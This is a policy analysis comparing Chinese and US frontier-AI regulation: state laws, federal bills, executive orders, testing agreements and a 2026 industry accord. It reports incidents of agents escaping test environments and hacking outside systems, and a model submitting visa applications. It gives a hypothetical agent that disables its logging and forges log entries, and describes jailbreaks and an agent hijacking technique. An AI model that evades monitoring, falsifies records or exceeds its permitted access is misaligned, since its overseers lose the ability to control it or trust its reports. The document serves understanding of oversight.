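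The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, compared eight developers in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. Its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators, and a panel of outside experts graded each company. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai, DeepSeek, xAI and Meta got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. Because xAI and Meta are American, the grades show a gap between the top three companies and the other five more than between the two countries. Companies also score higher for publishing their policies. In an earlier edition, the institute acknowledged that this is less common in Chinese business, and that Chinese companies have less need to regulate themselves because the government already regulates them.

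The most detailed Chinese testing comes from a state-backed laboratory. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, and no model reached red, which meant an unacceptable danger. But for biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, where they recommended stronger safeguards. The work shows that China has researchers who can test models for these risks well. The models are now more than a year old, and companies had no duty to act on the findings.

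US government testers at CAISI found weak safeguards in at least one Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1-0528. In September 2025 they reported that it complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the American models they tested. CAISI belongs to a rival government, and it ran the open weights on its own computers, without the filters on DeepSeek's public chatbot. Anyone who downloads the model can run it the same way, so filing a chatbot with regulators does little to make the weights safe.

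### What the rules are for

The evidence supports the view that China regulates public chatbots on the mainland more heavily before release than the United States regulates its own. Chinese officials test the product in advance and can keep it off the market until they are satisfied, while US federal testing is voluntary. An American politician who says that Chinese developers face no rules is wrong.

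The claim is weaker for frontier models. China's filing duty depends on who will use a service, with no threshold for compute or capability. A company must file for a small travel chatbot, but not for a powerful model that it uses only for its own research or offers only to customers abroad. This is nearly backwards for the dangers that worry AI safety researchers, because a model that can attack computer systems may be dangerous before it has any public users.

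The other reading is that the rules protect the Party's political control and leave catastrophic risk to voluntary guidance. The claim about catastrophic risk is well supported, since the test standard names no dangerous capabilities and the document that discusses them most fully is not binding. But it is too simple to say the rules protect political control, because most of the risks in the test are ones an American company would also want to avoid, such as racial discrimination and leaks of personal data. Political control does seem to be why officials insist on seeing a chatbot before the public does, as few governments would demand that for copyright or defamation.

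Bit Wise suggests that the filing system could later become a powerful tool for governing frontier risks, since regulators already have access to models before launch. This is plausible, and adding 100 questions about hacking and biology would only require revising the standard. Testing what a model can do would be harder, because the CAC would need specialists in cyberattacks and biological weapons and secure places for them to work, and its provincial offices mostly have experience policing the internet.

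## What US safety laws and bills require

American safety laws apply to a developer once it trains a large enough model, even if it never releases that model to the public. China's filing rules, by contrast, depend on who will use the model. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such safety laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three by the think tank AEI. Congress has not enacted one, but its members have written several bills, and the newest would go much further than the state laws.

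### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California's legislature passed the first ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down, hire outside auditors every year, and withhold the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that a model's size and cost were poor measures of its danger because a small specialised model could do as much harm as a large one.

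Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It uses the same compute threshold, so Newsom's objection to judging a model's danger by its size evidently wasn't decisive. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. It drops the first bill's requirements that developers be able to shut down their models and undergo audits, and its ban on releasing dangerous models. Several leading developers already had safety frameworks, so the biggest change for them was that the state could fine them for violating their own frameworks.

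The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was much stricter than the final one. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, reported in *We’re in the dumbest timeline* that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in December to replace the text with the wording of California's SB 53. The final deal follows SB 53 closely, but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

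In the summer of 2026, Illinois became the third state to set transparency and safety standards for frontier AI. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's law, SB 315, as the strongest framework of its kind in the country.

### The parts of a safety law

Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the 10²⁶ threshold but reserve the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is easy to check and the test spares small companies, but it can miss a well-funded laboratory that hasn't started selling anything. The main federal bill of 2026 also counts spending, in an attempt to fix this. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a "large" developer as one that has had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years,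 and a "very large" developer as one that has had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A company must meet both conditions, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion of its investors' money but earned nothing would still avoid the heavier duties.

A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That seems to be a mistake, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute, so a model could be as dangerous as today's frontier models while staying below 10²⁶ operations.

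The state laws and the FRONTIER Act both center on a developer's written safety framework. In California, developers choose their own danger thresholds. One company might add safeguards when a model gives a novice any real help with making a pathogen, and another only when the model can guide a novice through the whole process. Both would comply by following their own frameworks, which gives a cautious legal department some reason to commit to less. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year.

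An outside evaluator can check whether a company followed its framework or judge whether the framework is good enough. If the framework lists four tests of hacking ability, a compliance auditor can confirm that staff ran all four without judging whether more tests were needed. The FRONTIER Act would require a compliance audit of large developers every year. For very large developers, an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence, would also have to assess at least every six months whether their precautions were adequate.

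The bill's standard for adequacy is loose because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people, or ten expected deaths a year. If it also speeds up medical research enough to save 50 lives a year, it passes on a simple count of lives, although few governments would license a chemical plant with the same risk. The IVO would have to estimate both the risk and the benefits, and nobody has a reliable method for either.

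The developer would also choose and pay its own IVO, much as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The sponsors anticipated this conflict of interest, so an IVO would have to prove its independence from the industry and could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous. But people harmed by a model could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

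Which incidents must be reported depends heavily on how catastrophic risk is defined. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, both define it as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Both definitions include a model helping with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The federal bill also includes help with cyber weapons, while SB 53 includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A model that helped a criminal gang shut down a power grid could therefore fall outside California's definition.

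The two texts also share a list of reportable incidents: outsiders stealing or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. California counts theft and loss of control only if they lead to death or injury, a condition the FRONTIER Act doesn't include. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the press release announcing the bill, Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of its Republican sponsors, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. If nobody got hurt, California's rule on loss of control would not require a report, but the federal one probably would.

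Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives the state power to license AI models or to issue emergency orders against dangerous ones. Under a licensing system, a company has to wait for approval before releasing a model, so a regulator without enough staff would delay safe models. Under emergency powers, a company can release a model unless the regulator stops it, so an understaffed regulator would miss dangerous ones.

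Liability law determines who pays for harm after it occurs. Under ordinary US negligence law, a victim usually has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives victims a new right to sue. Some newer federal proposals would make lawsuits easier.

A company can be fined for breaching a duty even if no one is harmed. California's limit is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act sets the same limit but treats each day as a separate violation, so a company that ignored a duty for a year could owe up to $365 million.

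Congress must also decide whether a federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed or stops states from adding requirements of their own. The July bill would stop states from adding requirements for disclosure, audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risks.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Not enacted |
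| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the heavier duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Two tiers, based on revenue and spending over three years |
| Safety framework | Developer sets the content | Developer sets the content | Developer writes it to meet federal minimums |
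| Outside evaluation | Not compulsory | Not compulsory | Yearly audit; IVO for the largest developers |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Power to block a model | None | None | Emergency orders |
| New right for victims to sue | None | None | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
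| Effect on state law | None | None | Blocks state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

### An incident, hour by hour

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue and customers in California and New York uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent turns off the software that records its actions and writes false log entries to hide the gap. Nobody was testing it for deception. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, the company's engineers confirm what happened and conclude that the behaviour materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

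1. By 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 February, the company must report to the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.
2. By Tuesday 16 February, it must report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly in plain language, and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.
3. If the engineers find that the agent has also interfered with a hospital's equipment and put patients in immediate danger, California's deadline becomes 24 hours. The company must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 February.

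If the July FRONTIER Act had been in force, the company would also have had to report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The deadline could therefore pass before the engineers finished investigating. State attorneys general who had signed up for the reports would receive copies. Reporting 30 days late could bring a federal fine of up to $30 million.

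The company makes the first and most important judgement, which is whether an incident must be reported. If its lawyers decide that the agent's deception didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, the company has nothing to report, and the government may never learn enough to disagree. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem for very large developers, because the IVO could see internal records and speak to staff. Members of the public could also send incident reports to the Under Secretary. But the July bill left out the June draft's whistleblower protections. This was a serious omission, because employees are often best placed to know that a company has misclassified an incident. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a response from the advocacy group ARI, criticises the lack of any route for whistleblowers.

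### What the federal bills would add

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with two other members from each of their parties. It came out of their much longer June draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which also covered job losses, fraud and AI education (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). Separating the safety rules made sense because few members of Congress could agree on everything in the longer draft.

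Under the July bill, the commerce secretary can issue a provisional order restricting a model's development, release or internal use after making a preliminary judgement that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company normally gets a chance to fix the problem first. Once it receives the order, it has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order lasts no more than 45 days. To keep the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding. The final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding.

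A court could not review the provisional order until the final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose about six weeks of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. This would harm the company unfairly if the government were wrong, but a dangerous model could do damage in much less time than a lawsuit takes. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could face up to ten years in prison.

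An order would also cover new models that the same company trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. Otherwise the company could copy the model's abilities into a successor with a different name. But the order would not normally bind people outside the company who had already downloaded an open-weight model, so for those models the power would be useful mainly before release.

The same section would limit the government by making itself the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department's June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models might still be allowed, since the reported concern was foreign military access, but a company could use the rule to challenge similar action.

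Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill. She released a summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison from December, reports that Obernolte is not formally on the new version, though Trahan is still talking to him. It compares the bill with two other serious proposals: the draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican; and the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models.

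Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced an earlier proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. It would put the Energy Department in charge of testing, since the department already has secure laboratories and experience with nuclear weapons. Developers that released a model without taking part in the testing would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to give Congress options for managing or preventing superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation.

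| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Control over release | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | IVOs | Government can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government staff inside the companies | Government can block models it finds unacceptably dangerous | Limits on the pace of development; new liability |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Developer needs approval before release | A full licensing system |
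| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Developer must take part in testing before release | Options for managing superintelligence |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three newest proposals, and their case is convincing in theory. The Act would have government evaluators test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. Testing before internal use matters because the most dangerous use of a new model may be inside the company, for example helping to build its successor. CAISI could make developers limit how fast their models' capabilities grew or the resources they put into developing them. It could also make them keep a set level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban AI research that no person supervised.

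The draft SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Suppose a customer asks an agent to collect a competitor's prices and the agent breaks into the competitor's computers to get them. Under current law, the customer and the developer might each blame the other, since neither wanted a break-in. The act would give the competitor a clearer claim against the developer.

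Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, but the emergency power would start almost immediately. The government could therefore stop a model before having the evaluators to judge it properly. CAISI, whose budget is $10 million a year, would need far more money to put staff inside every leading company. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, a more realistic starting point, though Congress would still have had to provide the money.

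Schiff's bill has a similar staffing problem. Under a licensing system, companies would have to wait for the regulator before every frontier release. Hashim and colleagues describe licensing as formalising the Trump administration's current approach, which relies on the June 2026 order and the September accord. A licensing law would also apply to companies that had signed no agreement, and it would outlast the administration.

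A narrower proposal from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, concerns shutting down AI systems. SB 1047 also had a shutdown rule, but it covered only copies the developer controlled, since a developer cannot recall open weights.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes another proposal, a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a broader framework for catastrophic risks on the same day. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. A milder version of that criticism applies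 to the July FRONTIER Act, which would close off other federal powers in return for the new power it grants.

### The fight over state laws

The push to override state AI laws began before most of these bills existed. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Senate Republicans tried to save the ban by tying it to federal broadband money, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to override state laws through the annual defence bill also failed late that year.

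Trump then tried to pressure the states without Congress. In his order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. He told agencies to consider withholding some federal grants from states with such laws. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules but leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and their own purchases of AI.

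The first known use of that pressure was against a Republican legislator's AI transparency bill in Utah. Early in 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*. The bill was a poor example of a state law that threatened the industry, because it was fairly modest, AI companies didn't seem worried about it, and its supporters had presented it as a child-safety measure.

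In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that states kept passing AI laws despite the administration's position. In May, Illinois legislators passed SB 315. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes how opponents of regulation had spent the previous year disrupting executive orders, pushing for broad preemption and delaying a federal framework, which kept Congress from acting and gave states more reason to act.

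The June draft contained the three-year ban on state laws about AI development that people often associate with the FRONTIER Act. According to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft would still have allowed states to regulate how people used AI and victims to bring ordinary lawsuits. Roll Call reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

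In July, Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the ban to state laws on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and made it permanent. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws it was meant to displace. But the bill forbade states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations". SB 53 was already in force, so California could have argued that its obligations weren't new. The sponsors clearly meant the ban to cover SB 53, but a court might have had to decide.

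If the sponsors were right, the bill could have stopped California from enforcing its reporting rule some months before the federal replacement was working. The ban on state rules would have taken effect immediately, while developers would have had a year to publish their federal frameworks and the Under Secretary would have had 180 days to set up the system for receiving incident reports. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

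In September, Senate negotiators were still working on a bill that would override state laws. By early December, the November revision of the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and the MONITOR Act all left stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The shift also reflects the sponsors' party. All of them except Maloy are Democrats, who had less reason to trade away state laws once they had won the majority for the next Congress.

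### One national rule or several state ones

Supporters of a national rule point out that a developer releases the same model everywhere. If California wanted one test and Illinois another, the company would have to run both, even though most of its customers lived in neither state. One state's legislature could in practice set rules for the whole country without voters elsewhere having a say. The federal government also has specialists in nuclear and biological weapons, and intelligence about foreign hackers, that no state can match. Announcing the July bill, Trahan promised developers a "single, clear national standard", and Obernolte argued for oversight that didn't undermine American innovation. Other supporters put more weight on competition with China.

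The case for state authority rests mostly on Congress's record. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that the June draft would leave oversight largely to a federal government that had "repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections", as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The group also objected that the draft didn't address discrimination, fraud or harm to young people's mental health. This objection is weaker, since the draft left states free to regulate the use of AI, where most of those harms arise. But the first objection is hard to answer, because without the states the US would have no enforceable safety law for frontier models.

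State laws have also served as models for Congress. The FRONTIER Act's definitions of a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident closely follow SB 53, and its 72-hour deadline matches New York's. The ten-year ban on state AI regulation proposed in 2025 would have stopped states from developing these rules before anyone in Congress had written a replacement.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker for catastrophic risks than for AI in general. California's and New York's laws set the same compute and revenue thresholds, and a developer can usually write one framework for both. In the example above, the company could meet both deadlines by sending its report within 72 hours. The complaint would be stronger if a state introduced its own licensing system or required an incompatible test. Supporters of preemption are mostly arguing about laws that states might pass later.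 That concern is legitimate, but it could justify limiting conflicting requirements while keeping existing laws.

A federal minimum seems the better choice for now. It would cover developers everywhere and still let a state respond if federal officials failed to enforce it. The case for a single national rule would be much stronger once a federal regulator had shown it could do the job.

### Where the bills stand before January

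By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act had not cleared committee. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July and had taken no further action by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Members of both parties pushed Congress to act faster that month. Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce a safety bill within days. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The next day, Rep. Lori Trahan appealed to House leaders in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). None of these efforts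 had produced a law by early December.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then decide which AI bills get hearings and votes, so Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act has better prospects than the one she wrote with Obernolte. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will therefore need Republican support, and many Republicans still want to override state laws, so preemption could easily return as a condition of their support.

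New York's law takes effect two days before the new Congress meets. Any national rule Congress considers after that will have to replace or coexist with three state laws, up from the one in force at the start of 2026.

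## Federal testing and the 2026 accord with AI companies

Since Congress has passed none of these bills, the federal government depends mostly on agreements with developers. Companies let officials test their models, and in September 2026 six of them promised President Trump they would hire outside auditors. A company could refuse both the testing and the audits without breaking federal law, but the government has other powers it can use to put pressure on companies that refuse.

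### What CAISI tests, and what happens next

CAISI signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and it agreed to report its findings and suggest improvements. Under the agreements, the institute could not delay a release or require the companies to follow its advice.

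In one early case, Anthropic was free to release a model whatever government tests found. Before the company released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the institute and its British counterpart tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get round its safeguards. A month after the release, they reported that publicly known jailbreaks had defeated the safeguards they tested in most cases.

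The agreements work better when the developer already wants to fix the problem. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. They could take control of the agent about half the time by combining the flaws with a hijacking technique. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. No company wants to sell a product that strangers can take over, so CAISI didn't need legal power to get them fixed. It might need that power if a fix meant delaying a profitable model by three months.

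CAISI can download and test Chinese open-weight models without permission, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test the leading closed American models before release.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing. He said the US was leading China and he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", according to the newsletter binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed a similar order 12 days later (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026).

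It is unclear how much the text changed in between. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the period of early access to models was 90 days in an earlier draft and about a month in the final order. But Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes the order as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Both can be right if the 90-day period came from a draft older than the one Politico published. In that case, Trump's worry about China delayed the order but didn't change much of it.

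The part on frontier models is short. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces the full text, which gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
2. The NSA's director decides how well a model must do on it to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA.
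3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the first outside partners get the model. News reports often describe it as 30 days before release, which most readers would take to mean public release. If a developer planned to give a model to electricity companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, about two months before the public. Thirty days is a maximum, so the government could get much less time.

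The wording leaves some doubt about who decides whether a particular model is covered. Trump assigned "such a determination" to the NSA's director right after describing how to set the threshold, so the phrase may refer only to the threshold. But the NSA will probably decide in practice, because the benchmark is classified and the NSA's director has the final say on it. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, is only one of the bodies that the lead agencies consult.

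The order also states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that the order doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models either. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a briefing on the order, concludes that the government's leverage comes from incentives and partnership. One incentive is advice from the NSA, which knows more than any company about how foreign governments attack computer systems.

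Keeping the benchmark classified stops developers from training their models to pass it, but also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. The White House hasn't published the framework it finalised in August. The benchmark also measures only hacking, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens.

### The incidents of summer 2026

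Over the summer, AI agents got into computer systems that their developers had not meant them to access. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed tests in which models went beyond their test environments. On the day of the White House accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

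These incidents exposed a gap in the June order. They happened while companies were testing their models, so a government check just before release could have come too late. The order's benchmark is also designed to measure how well a model can hack, not whether it hacks without being asked, so a model's score might not predict whether it will stay inside its test environment.

Criminal law doesn't fill the gap well. In the June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but he relied on existing offences. The main federal hacking law generally requires intentional access, so prosecutors would struggle to use it against a company whose AI agent broke into someone else's system by accident.

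### The September order and the accord

On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order and a separate accord with six companies (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The two are easy to confuse because both use "Super Intelligence", his new term for AI.

Executive Order 14434 changed the government's term for AI to "super intelligence." According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term, and for now the new one covers everything that federal law already defines as AI. Trump also told his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a new legal definition for Congress to adopt. That could eventually change which systems federal law covers, but the order itself places no safety duties on developers.

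The safety promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Later reports list SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX. The companies agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
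- **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator** to assess the controls independently.
- **An independent committee of the board** to oversee the internal teams and hear from the auditors.

This is close to how banks and other large companies organise financial controls. It deals with the summer's incidents more directly than the June order does, because it applies during training and covers models that access systems they shouldn't. But the text is one page plus signatures, so the companies have to work out most of the detail. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop their own models, have not signed.

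Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, but the signatories left open the possibility of later making the measures law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

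### The SI Force and its deadlines

Trump announced the SI Force five days later to follow up on the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the national cyber director also run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

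An Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). In the task force's first action, taken before its first official meeting, its leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They didn't announce a penalty or a reporting deadline, whereas the California and New York laws set both.

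The SI Force has until 12 February 2027 to settle the government's role, 120 days after it adopted its charter on 15 October. One option is to let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, which *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says Clayton may allow. Clayton knows this model well because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). American stockbrokers have a self-regulatory body, FINRA, that can fine or expel them. It works because the law requires most of them to join and the SEC supervises it. An AI body without mandatory membership and federal supervision would be closer to a trade association.

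The September accord had no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026):

| Layer of control | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Have minimum internal standards in place |
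| Internal team | Form the team | |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | |
| Board committee | | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance |

According to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), the December work includes roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity. The companies must also publish a process for setting up controls that stop models from accessing technical systems in unexpected ways.

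These steps are modest. A company meets the auditor deadline by hiring an auditor, who then has no deadline to finish any work. The hiring deadline is also a month before the companies' minimum standards are due, so the auditors may at first have little to audit against. The commitment to a board meeting is only to "aim" for one.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Two signatories had already gone further than the December deadline requires. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently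 within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators inside a company can see things a test of the finished model would miss, such as what agents do during the company's own research. This matters because the summer's incidents happened during testing. The accord allows for an external "auditor or evaluator", so these organisations could plausibly meet the requirement.

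Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Their access may be similar, but Anthropic can ask METR to leave, while a bank can't do that to its examiners. This gives METR some reason to soften its criticism if it wants to keep its access.

### What happens if a company misses a date

The accord sets no penalties, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) confirms that the new deadlines haven't changed this. A company that hadn't hired an auditor by December 31 would face bad publicity and a difficult conversation with Clayton.

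The promises could still become enforceable indirectly. If a company writes them into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, the state can fine it for not following them. The FTC might also treat a public promise about safety as deceptive if the company never intended to keep it. That would be a new use of the law in this field, and the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers.

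The FTC is already investigating two of the signatories for possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later in October and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

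Companies can decline to join the accord or to share a model under the June order, but they can't ignore an FTC subpoena. The agency's powers are poorly suited to catastrophic risk. It can investigate whether Anthropic told customers the truth about its safeguards, but it has no general power to decide that a truthfully described model is too dangerous to release. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the SI Force, which receives the companies' voluntary promises. The companies may find it hard to refuse him because his agency is investigating two of them.

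### Do companies need approval in practice?

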